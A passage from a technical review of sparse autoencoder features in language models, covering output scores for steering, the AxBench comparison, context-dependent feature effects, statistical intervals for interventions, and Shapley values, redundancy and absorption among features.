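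Output tokens can also help to find inputs for "dead" features, which are never active on the texts in a collection. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features from Gemma-2-2B and used each feature's VocabProj and TokenChange results to build 1,600 prompts for it. They found an activating prompt for 62% of the residual stream features but only 9.1% of the MLP features. In most successful cases, the prompt was just a start-of-text marker and one token. With so many attempts, some random prompts might also succeed, so comparing these results with random tokens would show how much the output evidence contributed.

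### The input score and the output score

Arad and colleagues replace the written descriptions with two numbers. Both calculations start with the 20 tokens that score highest when the logit lens is applied to the feature's decoder direction.

The input score measures how well these 20 tokens match the ones that activate the feature. The researchers collect between 20 and 100 texts that strongly activate the feature and take the most strongly activating token from each. The score is the fraction of the tokens taken from the texts that are among the 20. For example, 37 matches in 45 texts would give a score of 0.82.

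The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model produce one of the 20 tokens. It uses a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and a steering factor of 10, which means adding ten times the activation of the most active feature to the tested feature's own activation. Of the 20 tokens, only the one that ranks highest in the model's predictions counts. If this token has rank r and probability p, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary, then

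P = (1 − r/|V|) p

and

S_out = P(after amplification) − P(before).

In a hypothetical example, a model has a feature for hair and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, about the size of Gemma 2's. Before the feature is amplified, the best-ranked of its 20 tokens has rank 4,000 and probability 0.00002. Afterwards it has rank 2 and probability 0.30.

| | Rank | Rank weight | Probability | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
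| Before | 4,000 | 0.984 | 0.00002 | 0.0000197 |
| After | 2 | 0.999992 | 0.30 | 0.2999977 |

The output score is 0.29998, almost exactly the rise in probability. The rank weight can never have much effect on the score. A token with rank r has a probability of at most 1/r, because r tokens, including itself, are at least as likely and the probabilities add up to 1. So the weight lowers P by at most (r/|V|) × (1/r) = 1/|V|, which here is about 0.000004. Since P is usually close to zero before amplification, Arad and colleagues can calculate the score from the amplified run alone.

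In effect, the output score is the probability of the most likely of the feature's 20 logit-lens tokens after the feature is strongly amplified, so a score of 0.01 means a probability of about 1%. The other 19 tokens don't affect the score. A feature that gives all 20 tokens a probability of 4% each scores 0.04, although their combined probability is 80%, while one that gives a single token 30% and the others nothing scores 0.30. A feature therefore scores lower if it splits its effect between "hair", "Hair" and "hairs".

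### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues call features with high input scores "input features" and those with high output scores "output features". They calculated both scores for 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, or 6,800 features in total.

In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often promoted words that go with their top tokens instead of the tokens themselves. For example, amplifying a feature whose top token was "contact" made Gemma-2-2B write about "lenses".

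The high input scores in early layers are partly what one would expect from a model that uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. They show that the decoder direction resembles the embeddings of the activating tokens, but the feature may still influence the output.

To test whether the output score predicts successful steering, Arad and colleagues had the models continue 50 short openings for up to 20 tokens and counted how many of the generated tokens were among the steered feature's 20 logit-lens tokens. Without filtering, the average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text. About 60% of the features had an output score below 0.01, and removing them raised the average by about 0.4. With a threshold of 0.9, the average was 1.1 to 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random had no significant effect.

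The filter wasn't simply selecting later layers, because it also helped when the researchers tested only features from those layers. But both the filter and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens. The result therefore shows that the effect on one prompt carries over to other prompts and longer texts, but not that the tokens capture the concept someone wants to steer towards.

### The AxBench comparison

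*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test. It pairs concepts with SAE features and steers with each feature while the model answers ordinary instructions. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. SAE features originally scored poorly on this benchmark.

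Arad and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of concepts and features from two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The table shows their results with and without the output-score filter, along with AxBench's published results for other methods. ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from labelled examples, and LoRA trains a small set of additional weights.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
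|---|---|---|
| SAE, published by *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, no filter, Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper claims that filtering features improves SAE steering by a factor of two to three. That figure compares the filtered features with AxBench's published scores, but the paper's own experiment gave higher scores than AxBench's even without a filter. Within that experiment, the strictest filter raised the score by a factor of about 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31.

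Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores rose because they sampled different instructions or because the judge was unstable. The order of averaging may also have raised the scores. They average each rating over all the answers for a concept and then take the harmonic mean. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) follow AxBench's procedure in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* and take the harmonic mean for each answer before averaging. Suppose one answer gets 2, 2 and 0 for concept, fluency and relevance, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Each answer has a harmonic mean of 0, so AxBench's procedure gives 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 2 and 1, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first can never give a lower score, so it may explain part of the gap between Arad and colleagues' scores and the published results.

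The comparison with other methods is also uneven, because the filtered average covers only concepts whose features passed, while the scores for prompting, LoRA and ReFT-r1 cover all the concepts. Someone who wants to steer towards a concept whose feature failed the filter still needs another method.

Later results are mixed. Liu and colleagues tested the output-score filter on 500 pairs from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and found no gain. They compared average steering scores across different proportions of retained pairs. Their own filter did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than the output-score filter, which implies that the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter. In this smaller model, features with high output scores were less likely to produce fluent and relevant answers. Liu and colleagues don't treat their result as a refutation, because they also used a different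 judge, different instructions and weaker steering, and did not repeat the test on the 9B model.

Wang and colleagues, however, found that selecting features by output score in Gemma-2-2B raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.233. They used layer 12 and trained their own SAEs, so model size alone can't explain why Liu and colleagues found no gain.

### What a low or high output score can hide

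A feature from layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B shows how a feature can affect the output and still get a low output score. Its top tokens are all variants of "primary", and it has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model kept repeating "school", as if continuing from "primary". Later layers apparently used the feature to predict the next word. The output score counts only the feature's top tokens, which didn't include "school". A low output score therefore means that the feature doesn't promote the tokens its own direction points to, though it may still affect the output in other ways.

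The score also misses effects that don't reduce to a few words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that descriptions based on the vocabulary may fail for some features, such as those that track a token's position in the text. A feature that makes the model write in French might make thousands of tokens slightly more likely without making any one of them likely. A feature that mainly suppresses certain tokens can also score close to zero, because the 20 tokens come from the top of the list.

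Another limitation is that the output score uses a single prompt, "In my experience,". The British-spelling feature may favour "ise" over "ize" after "apolog", but neither is a plausible continuation of this prompt. The feature's score could therefore be low even if it determines the spelling in every letter the model writes.

The strength used for the output score, a factor of 10, is also higher than is normal for steering. In three of Arad and colleagues' examples, the best factors were 1.6, 4 and 6. An output score above 0.9 means the model is almost certain to produce one particular token after "In my experience,". At a factor of 10, that token may be the start of endless repetition. Their feature for hair, from layer 22, has an output score of 0.81. It produced a readable sentence about a girl's messy hair at its best strength and only the word "hair" at a higher one. Because the score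 is based on one token at one strength, it can't distinguish a feature that works well at moderate strengths from one that only breaks the text.

### Other ways to score the output

Several later scores don't use the logit-lens tokens. One, from Wang and colleagues, measures how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its most likely next token. With the setting they use, confidence is −log p, where p is that token's probability, so lower values mean greater confidence. If p rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the value falls from 1.61 to 0.22, a change of −1.39. They select features that cause large changes in either direction.

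| Average steering score | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

These figures amount to gains of 41%, 37% and 13% over the output score, or 30% on average. The paper reports an average gain of 52.52%, which may come from averaging over individual SAEs. The comparison may favour the new method, because Wang and colleagues steered with several candidate subsets of features and kept the one that worked best for each SAE. The score still depends on one short prompt and a factor of 10.

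*Look Before You Steer* clamps a feature, adds up the absolute changes in all token probabilities, averages the total over several prompts and discards features that score below 0.01. A feature that moves 0.5% of the probability from some tokens to others scores exactly 0.01, because that probability is counted once where it is lost and once where it is gained. This score would pick up both the "primary" feature and a feature that favours French. But like the change in confidence, it doesn't indicate whether the effect is related to the feature's label.

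Liu and colleagues keep the description in the score and measure it where the feature is already active. They amplify the feature in such a text and list the 30 tokens whose logits rise most and the 30 whose logits fall most. A language model decides which of these tokens fit the description. Their score, which they also call an output score, is

(increases that fit the description − decreases that fit it) / (all listed increases).

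Suppose three tokens rise by 3, 2 and 1, and the description fits the first two. If it also fits a token that falls by 1, the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The subtraction penalizes vague descriptions that fit almost any token.

On 100 features from Gemma-2-2B, descriptions from the automated system averaged 66.7% on this score, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. The system could revise each description up to ten times using feedback from the same score, while TokenChange had one attempt and used random passages. The difference therefore shows the value of revision more than a fault in TokenChange. The system also found a feature in the first layer that is active on "progress" and related words but promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

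Other researchers change how they choose features but measure the output in the same way. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) selects high-scoring features together with others whose directions are close to theirs, because an SAE may split one concept over several similar features, each with a low score. *Steering LLMs?* uses labelled examples to select and label features, and reports that SAEs then come close to LoRA on AxBench. This suggests that inaccurate labels, as well as ineffective features, contributed to the poor original results.

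A feature that steers well may have a simpler role than its effect suggests. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, consider a feature that makes a model stop and reconsider its reasoning when amplified. The feature might represent uncertainty, or it might just raise the probability of the word "Wait", after which the model reconsiders because it has written that word. An output score can't distinguish these cases, since either kind of feature could promote "Wait" equally. Lin and colleagues propose measuring how widely the influences on a feature's activation are spread over the preceding text. A feature that responds to a few nearby words is more likely to be word-level, although they treat this measure as correlational evidence too.

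## Does a feature have the same effect in every context?

Removing a feature subtracts z_j d_j from the activation vector, so the edit always lies along the feature's fixed decoder direction. The effect on the output varies with context because later layers combine the edit with everything else in the text. The same feature can promote a word on one prompt, suppress it on another and do nothing on a third.

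### How one edit produces different effects

Normalization is the simplest cause of differences in a feature's effect across contexts. The model rescales each activation vector to a standard length before passing it to a layer, so an edit of a given length has a smaller effect when the original vector is long.

Attention determines whether an edit to a feature affects predictions at later tokens. If a researcher removes a feature at the word "colour", the change reaches later tokens only through attention heads that read from "colour". In a text where those heads read from other words, the same edit barely affects those predictions.

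Later neurons can reverse a feature's effect by combining it with another property of the text. Suppose a feature represents negation, and the metric is the logit of "recommend" minus the logit of "avoid". Removing the feature should raise the metric after "The film was not good, so I" and lower it after "The film was not bad, so I". In a toy version, the metric is −ab, where a is the feature's activation and b is +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". If a is 2, removing the feature changes the metric by +2 for "good" and −2 for "bad".

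Both the activation and the gradient of the metric therefore vary between prompts. This is why Guo and colleagues define the average first-order effect by multiplying the edit by the gradient on each prompt before averaging.

### What an average hides

Suppose the negation feature has activation 2 on one pair of film reviews and 1 on another. Its effects on the four reviews are +2, −2, +1 and −1, which average to zero even though the feature changes the output on every one. The table compares this feature with two other invented features.

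| Feature | Effects on four prompts | Signed mean | Mean absolute effect | Prompts changed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | +2, −2, +1, −1 | 0 | 1.5 | 4 of 4 |
| Steady | +1.5, +1.5, +1.5, +1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 of 4 |
| Occasional | +6, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 of 4 |

No single column separates all three features. The signed mean doesn't show the negation feature's effect and is the same for the other two features. The mean absolute effect is the same for all three. The share of affected prompts distinguishes the occasional feature, but it doesn't measure the size of the effects and it depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 1.2, the negation feature would count as affecting only two prompts.

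The mean absolute effect can't be negative, so a value above zero is weak evidence until the researcher compares it with the value for matched random features.

The average also depends on whether it includes prompts where the feature is inactive. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026), which tests features for letters of the alphabet, includes them. If a feature has an effect of 2 on each of six prompts and is inactive on two more, its average effect is 2 when it is active and 1.5 over all eight prompts. The average over all eight measures how much the behaviour on the whole set of prompts depends on the feature.

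### When the average is wrong about single inputs

An informal post, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, describes an SAE feature that seemed important for completing a sentence with the right name. Tests on all the prompts supported this. But the feature's activations showed that it was involved only when the repeated name came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". If such a feature has an effect of 2 on these prompts and 0 on the others, its average effect over an even mixture is 1, which does not match its effect on any prompt.

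The larger studies of this problem use steering vectors instead of SAE features. These vectors are computed from differences between average activations. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested two chat models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. In several sets, the vector pushed almost half of the inputs away from the intended answer. Some of the variation was unrelated to the concept, since the same vector could work better when the intended answer was labelled A than B, even though the examples used to build it were balanced.

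Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same pattern in 36 sets of questions. They built steering vectors in seven ways, and all seven had the intended effect on average. But about a third of samples moved the opposite way, ranging from 3% to 50% across the sets. The vectors worked more reliably when the activation differences averaged to build them pointed in similar directions. An SAE might separate concepts that such a vector mixes, so these rates may not carry over to features.

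In a reply to a comment, the post's author recommends reporting the variance of the effects along with their mean. The author also warns against removing prompts until the variance is small, since this easily becomes choosing the data to fit the claim.

### Value-like and pointer-like features

The most detailed study of SAE features, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), introduces Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. This method removes the same feature in many contexts and compares the resulting changes in the logits across the whole vocabulary.

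The terms "value-like" and "pointer-like" come from programming, where a value is a piece of data and a pointer is the address where data is stored. A value-like feature carries fixed information. For example, a feature for Paris means the same thing in a question about capitals and in a travel guide. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the context supplies, such as copying the word that followed the current phrase the last time it appeared.

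They used five tasks to find features of each kind.

| Task | What the model has to do | Expected kind |
|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | Find an earlier occurrence of a string of random words and copy the word that followed it | Pointer-like |
| Word Content | Learn from the prompt that "produce" and "smell" go with the label "find", then spot the pair among other words | Pointer-like |
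| PrOntoQA | Apply a rule about made-up words, such as "Every storpist is a stopin" | Pointer-like |
| Token Translation | Translate a word after a few examples, such as "apple" into German | Mixed |
| RAVEL | Name the country of a city | Value-like |

All the experiments used Gemma-2-2B and three SAEs on the residual stream after layer 12, each with about 65,000 features. One was a ReLU SAE, which keeps every positive activation, and another was a TopK SAE. The third was a Matryoshka Batch TopK SAE, which keeps the highest activations across a batch of tokens and is trained with small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

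For each of the first four tasks, Hoang and colleagues collected 50,000 examples that the model answered correctly. They selected features that were active at the final token in at least 90% of the examples and across nearly all groups of related prompts. This gave 4 to 78 features for each combination of task and SAE. Some features were selected for several tasks, especially with the TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, but none of these were selected for RAVEL.

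For RAVEL, they trained a mask to select features to copy from a prompt about one city into a prompt about another. Copying the selected features from a Tokyo prompt into a Paris prompt should make the model answer "Japan" while preserving other facts about Paris, such as its language. The mask selected 12,900 features in the ReLU SAE, 2,828 in the TopK SAE and 3,654 in the Matryoshka SAE. The ReLU features make up a fifth of that SAE's dictionary, so many of them may have little to do with countries, and "value-like" is a loose label for them.

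### The selected features matter together

Before comparing individual effects, Hoang and colleagues tested whether the features from the first four tasks contribute to the answers. They set every feature in a selection to zero at the final token, added back the reconstruction error and measured accuracy. Without the ablation, accuracy was 100%, because they had kept only examples the model answered correctly. The second number in each cell is the accuracy after removing an equally large set of other features with similar frequency and strength, averaged over 20 such sets.

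| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | 95.7% vs 98.3% | 65.1% vs 95.7% | 64.3% vs 95.8% |
| Word Content | 76.5% vs 93.4% | 18.4% vs 93.6% | 19.9% vs 94.7% |
| PrOntoQA | 71.3% vs 94.4% | 47.1% vs 95.7% | 17.9% vs 92.1% |
| Token Translation | 89.9% vs 98.7% | 72.9% vs 98.2% | 66.0% vs 97.5% |

Accuracy fell by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, always more than with the control features. The controls can't have been matched exactly, because every feature that met the thresholds had already been selected, so they were probably active on fewer of the task's prompts. But most of the gaps are too large for imperfect matching to explain.

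The size of the drop depends heavily on the SAE. On PrOntoQA, removing 20 Matryoshka features lowered the score by 82.1 points, while removing 78 ReLU features lowered it by only 28.7. Because the features were removed as sets, these results don't show that any single feature is necessary.

### Measuring agreement between effects

Hoang and colleagues compared a feature's effects across up to 64 contexts in which it was active. In each context, they ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction with and without the feature and recorded the change in every logit. This gave one vector per context, with about 256,000 entries. They scaled each vector to length 1 so that they compared only directions.

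The directed-ray score is the average cosine similarity between these directions:

C = (sum of v_i · v_k over all ordered pairs with i ≠ k) / (n(n − 1)),

where v_i is the direction of the change in context i and n is the number of contexts. A score of 1 means that the feature changes the logits in the same direction every time. Hoang and colleagues call the cloud a directed ray if the score is at least 0.80.

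For the negation feature, suppose all four changes lie on one line in logit space, two pointing each way. Of the six pairs of contexts, two have changes in the same direction and four have changes in opposite directions, so the score is (2 − 4)/6, or −0.33. A low score can therefore come from a very orderly pattern, so the method also tests whether the effects lie on one line with both signs, fall into several separate directions, or vary within a space of a few dimensions.

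The table gives each result as a share of the features with at least eight non-zero effects. The pointer-like column combines the four prompt-based tasks and all three SAEs, and counts a feature once for each task that selected it.

| Pattern of effects | Pointer-like (239) | Value-like, ReLU (7,715) | Value-like, TopK (1,167) | Value-like, Matryoshka (1,750) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared direction (directed ray) | 1.3% | 0.06% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
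| One line with both signs, or several directions | 0% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| A few dimensions | 1.3% | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| Many dimensions, or diffuse | 31.0% | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| No pattern fitted | 66.5% | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |

Hoang and colleagues conclude that features with one consistent effect on the logits are rare. Only 28 of the 10,871 cases in the table qualify. They also conclude that value-like features have more structured effects than pointer-like ones.

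The first conclusion is convincing for effects on the whole vocabulary, but consistency across the whole vocabulary is a demanding standard. Suppose removing a feature always lowers the logit of "France" by 2 and also shifts every other logit up or down by 0.01, in a pattern that is unrelated between prompts. Because there are about 256,000 of these small shifts, the cosine similarity between the feature's effects in two contexts is only about 0.14. The feature would fail the test by a wide margin, even though its effect on "France" is always the same.

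Scaling every vector to length 1 also gives a tiny effect as much weight as a large one. Hoang and colleagues flag features whose effects vary greatly in size, but the flag doesn't change a feature's category.

A more serious problem is that differences in sample size may distort the comparison between the two kinds of feature. An eight-dimensional space counts as "a few dimensions", and eight vectors can never span more than eight dimensions. Under the published rules, a feature with exactly eight contexts can therefore pass this test even if its effects are all perpendicular to each other. The pointer-like features were active on at least 90% of 50,000 examples, so nearly all of them should have had the full 64 contexts. The RAVEL features were often active much less. About 45% of them had too few effects to analyse at all, and many others may have had only slightly more than eight. Some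 of the apparent structure in value-like features could therefore come from small samples. Comparing features with the same number of contexts would settle this.

### A consistent role with inconsistent logits

If pointer-like features do the same job every time, we would expect their effects to be diffuse. Suppose a copying feature adds 2 to the logit of whichever word the model should copy. Removing the feature lowers the logit of "apple" by 2 when the word is "apple", and the logit of "car" by 2 when the word is "car". These two changes are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. But if the metric is the logit of the correct answer on each prompt, the effect is −2 both times.

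Whether this feature looks consistent therefore depends on the metric. The joint ablations used accuracy, which is scored against each prompt's own correct answer, and showed large effects for many of the same features that have no stable direction in logit space. Someone explaining how the model copies words can call such an effect consistent, but can't rely on it to steer the model towards a particular word, because the result depends on the prompt.

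All of this evidence comes from one layer of one model and from artificial prompts. In ordinary text, a model may retrieve facts and follow instructions from the prompt at the same time.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer an account of why the strength of an effect varies. They choose a set of tokens that express a concept and measure the total probability q of those tokens. For a small edit,

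change in q ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment.

Capacity measures how strongly the edit changes the logits. It is the standard deviation of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its current probability. Responsiveness equals √(q(1 − q)), so it is highest when the concept's probability q is one half and close to zero when the concept is almost impossible or almost certain. Alignment is the correlation, with the same weights, between the logit changes and membership of the concept's set of tokens. It is positive if the edit favours the concept and negative if it suppresses it.

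If the British ending "ise" has a probability of 0.4 after "apolog", responsiveness is 0.49. If it has a probability of one in a million after "Two plus two equals", responsiveness is 0.001. Even an edit with high capacity and perfect alignment can hardly raise the probability of "ise" in the second text, unless the edit is too strong for the small-edit formula to apply.

Shafran and Geva tested the account on 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 16,000 passages of ordinary web text, added a direction for each concept, and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make the edit suppress the concept. When all three factors were low, the effect was practically zero.

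A feature's effect also depends on where the edit is made. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", adding a direction for "green" had an estimated effect on the final probability of "green" that was 3.2 times as large at the word "green" as at the last word, seven positions later. The last word had more than three times the capacity of earlier positions, but its alignment was 0.14, compared with 0.88 at "green".

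They also calculated the direction that would best promote a concept in each context. When they used a direction from one context in another, it kept, on average, less than a tenth of its alignment at an early layer and at most 40% at later layers. A fixed direction is therefore usually far from the best one for a given text, though it may still work to some degree in many texts.

The formula multiplies the three factors, so a low value for any of them weakens the effect. The useful findings are how much each factor varies in practice and how often directions fail to transfer. Responsiveness is a factor because the effect is measured in probabilities. It would drop out if the metric were a logit difference, but the variation caused by later layers would remain. Shafran and Geva tested directions from average differences and from linear classifiers, not SAE features. The formula applies to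 any small edit, including −z_j d_j, but the percentages may differ for features.

### Stating the uncertainty

If effects vary this much, the result of an experiment depends on which prompts the researcher happened to test. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes writing every reported effect as

θ = E[Y(X, I)],

the expected value of a score Y between 0 and 1. The input X comes from a named distribution of texts, and the intervention I comes from a named distribution of edits. For zero ablation of one feature, there is only one possible edit. For resample ablation, the distribution describes how the researcher draws the replacement values.

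How closely a simplified network matches the original can depend heavily on the distribution of edits used to test it. Asiaee tested a simplified version of an image classifier that kept 256 of its 512 hidden units. Each test swapped some of these units' values between two images, then compared the predictions of the simplified and original networks. They agreed in 99.0% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and in 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

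An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. If she instead checks the interval after every batch and stops when it excludes zero, she will report an effect that isn't there more often than the stated 5%. Asiaee uses intervals that stay valid however often she looks. With n tests and an allowed error rate δ, a simple fixed interval extends

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

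on either side of the estimate. The version for repeated checks replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²). These smaller error rates add up to δ over all possible values of n, so the total risk stays within the limit. After 2,000 tests with δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.030 for the fixed interval and 0.070 for the one that allows repeated checks.

A second method gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For each possible value of the true mean, it places imaginary bets that would be fair if that value were right. It rules the value out if the winnings ever reach 20 times the stake, which has at most a 1 in 20 chance of happening when the bets are fair. In tests of groups of attention heads in GPT-2 Small, this method reduced the margin after 2,000 tests from about 0.070 to about 0.005.

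Researchers also tend to test more in contexts where they have already found an effect, which can bias the average. Suppose resample ablation is meant to draw from two replacement texts with equal probability, one with an effect of 1 and the other with an effect of 0.2. The true average is 0.6. If the researcher uses the first text 80% of the time because it looks interesting, the unweighted average rises to 0.84. Asiaee corrects this by multiplying each effect by its intended probability divided by the probability actually used. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the first text and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the second, which bring the expected average back to 0.6.

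Searching many features for the largest effect needs a further correction. The simplest is to divide δ by the number of features, so with 100 features, each needs a 99.95% interval.

Asiaee's method requires scores with known limits, which logit differences don't have. Clipping them solves this, but the limits have to preserve negative effects. For example, clipping the negation feature's effects of +2, −2, +1 and −1 to between 0 and 1 gives 1, 0, 1 and 0, which raises the average from 0 to 0.5 and removes the sign reversals.

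A narrow interval around the mean also does not show how much individual effects vary. With enough film reviews, a researcher could establish that the negation feature's average effect is within 0.01 of zero, even if removing the feature greatly raises the metric on some reviews and greatly lowers it on others. The share of prompts on which removal changes the metric by more than a chosen amount is more informative, and it already lies between 0 and 1. She could report one interval for the share with a large positive effect and another for the share with a large negative effect.

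These intervals also assume that the tests are independent. A thousand prompts from one template may share the same quirk, so they can provide much less evidence than a thousand unrelated texts. *When Trees Are Not Enough* averages the prompts for each letter, then calculates intervals across letters. Its 416 prompts therefore count as 26 observations, which usually gives a wider interval but one that better reflects the uncertainty in a claim about letters in general.

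## What happens when several features carry the same information?

Suppose two features both carry the information that a letter is in British English, and either one is enough for the model to write "-ise" rather than "-ize". If a researcher removes one, the other remains and the output stays the same. She would conclude that neither matters if she tested them only one at a time.

### Two small cases

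Let a and b be the activations of two features. Both are 1 on some input, and removing a feature sets its activation to 0. If either feature alone is enough, the output metric could be F = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 1 unless both features are removed. If both are necessary, it could be F = ab. The table shows the change in F under different tests.

| | Either is enough: F = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | Both are necessary: F = ab |
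|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature | 0 | −1 |
| Sum of the two single removals | 0 | −2 |
| Removing both features | −1 | −1 |
| Gradient estimate for removing one | 0 | −1 |
| Restoring one after removing both | +1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, per feature | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shapley value, per feature | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the first case, the slope with respect to a is 1 − b, which is zero while b is 1. The gradient estimate therefore exactly matches the effect of removing a alone, and a more accurate estimate would not reveal the redundancy. In the second case, each feature seems responsible for the whole output, so the individual effects add up to twice the joint effect.

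Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these patterns OR gates and AND gates. They prove that removing components one at a time finds every member of an AND gate but not of an OR gate, while restoring components to a damaged run does the reverse. Both tests find components whose effects add up.

Using both tests can still miss a feature that affects the output. Suppose the output F is 1 if at least two of three features are active and 0 otherwise, and all three are active. Removing one feature leaves F at 1, and restoring one after removing all three leaves F at 0, although F depends on all three.

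### Shapley values

Integrated gradients gives each feature half of the joint effect when both activations shrink to zero together. Shapley values reach the same answer using only complete removals. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Imagine removing the features one after another, in every possible order, and recording how much F changes when feature j goes. The average of these changes is the Shapley value of j. For n features, it equals

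φ_j = sum over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [F(without S and j) − F(without S)],

where S runs over all sets of features that don't include j, and |S| is the number of features in S.

When either feature is enough, removing feature a first changes nothing and removing it second changes F by −1, so its average over the two orders is −0.5. When both are necessary, removing feature a first changes F by −1 and removing it second changes nothing, so the average is again −0.5. These averages always add up to the effect of removing everything, and a redundant feature no longer scores zero. But a score of −0.5 doesn't show whether the model can do without the feature.

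Shapley values also shrink as the number of copies grows. If an SAE has 100 features that can each do the same job, each gets a value of −0.01, and someone who keeps only features above a threshold in magnitude might discard them all.

Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model once for every subset of the features, which is 65,536 runs for 16 features and about 10^60 for 200. Researchers can instead estimate the values by removing the features in randomly sampled orders. With 200 features active at one token, 100 orders take about 20,000 runs per prompt, compared with 201 for a baseline run and removing each feature on its own. If removing a feature changes F by 0 in half of the orders and by −1 in the other half, 100 orders give a standard error of 0.05 for its estimated Shapley value.

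Explaining a simpler function than the language model takes less compute. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from SAE features in GPT-2 Small, then calculated Shapley values for the classifiers. For a linear classifier, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation, so calculating it needs no further runs of the language model. The sizes of the Shapley values correlated only weakly with the sizes of measured steering effects on the language model's output (0.26 for the linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network), and their signs did not predict the direction of the effects.

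This result is a reason not to use a classifier as a substitute for the model, since the classifier may rely on features that the model does not use. It is weaker evidence against Shapley values themselves, because the experiment compared them with the effects of intervening on single features. When two features carry the same information, intervening on one may have no effect, even though each should get half the credit.

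### Splitting and absorption

An SAE can split one concept across several features. One British-spelling feature might be active on words like "colour" and another on words like "realise". Removing either feature affects only the texts where it is active, so its average effect across all texts understates the importance of British spelling. If both features are active together, removing one can also have little effect because the other still carries the information.

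Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, cite earlier measurements of about 1.5 to 3 features per concept, though not for the SAE they used. The number depends on the SAE as well as the language model. For this reason, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which compares SAEs trained on the same layer of an image model from different random starting points, allows up to eight features in one SAE to stand in for a single feature in the other.

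Absorption hides a feature's role in a different way. Suppose an SAE has a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for the word "lion". If their directions are perpendicular and each has length 1, activating both at 1 on "lion" incurs a larger sparsity penalty than a single activation of 1.41 along the combined direction. The SAE can therefore keep the general feature inactive on "lion", even though the word starts with L, and build the first-letter direction into the "lion" feature.

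On "lion", only the specific feature carries the first-letter information, and its label doesn't mention the letter. Removing the general first-letter feature therefore does nothing, even if the model is using the letter to spell the word. Removing the specific feature takes away information about both the animal and the letter.

A dictionary can show absorption without the model using a substitute feature. The blog post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* by kubadvorak compares two measures of absorption on whether a word is capitalized. The first checks whether a single unexpected feature contributes most of the activation's component along the concept's direction. By this measure, 12% of 130 cases showed absorption, against 3% for random directions. The second uses integrated gradients to check for a single substitute that influences the model's answer. None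 of the 727 candidate tokens in Gemma-2-2B or the 273 in Gemma-2-9B had one. The difference rests on the one property with enough data. Both measures also test for one dominant substitute, so they could miss information that the model uses but that is spread over several features.

### Copies at other tokens and layers

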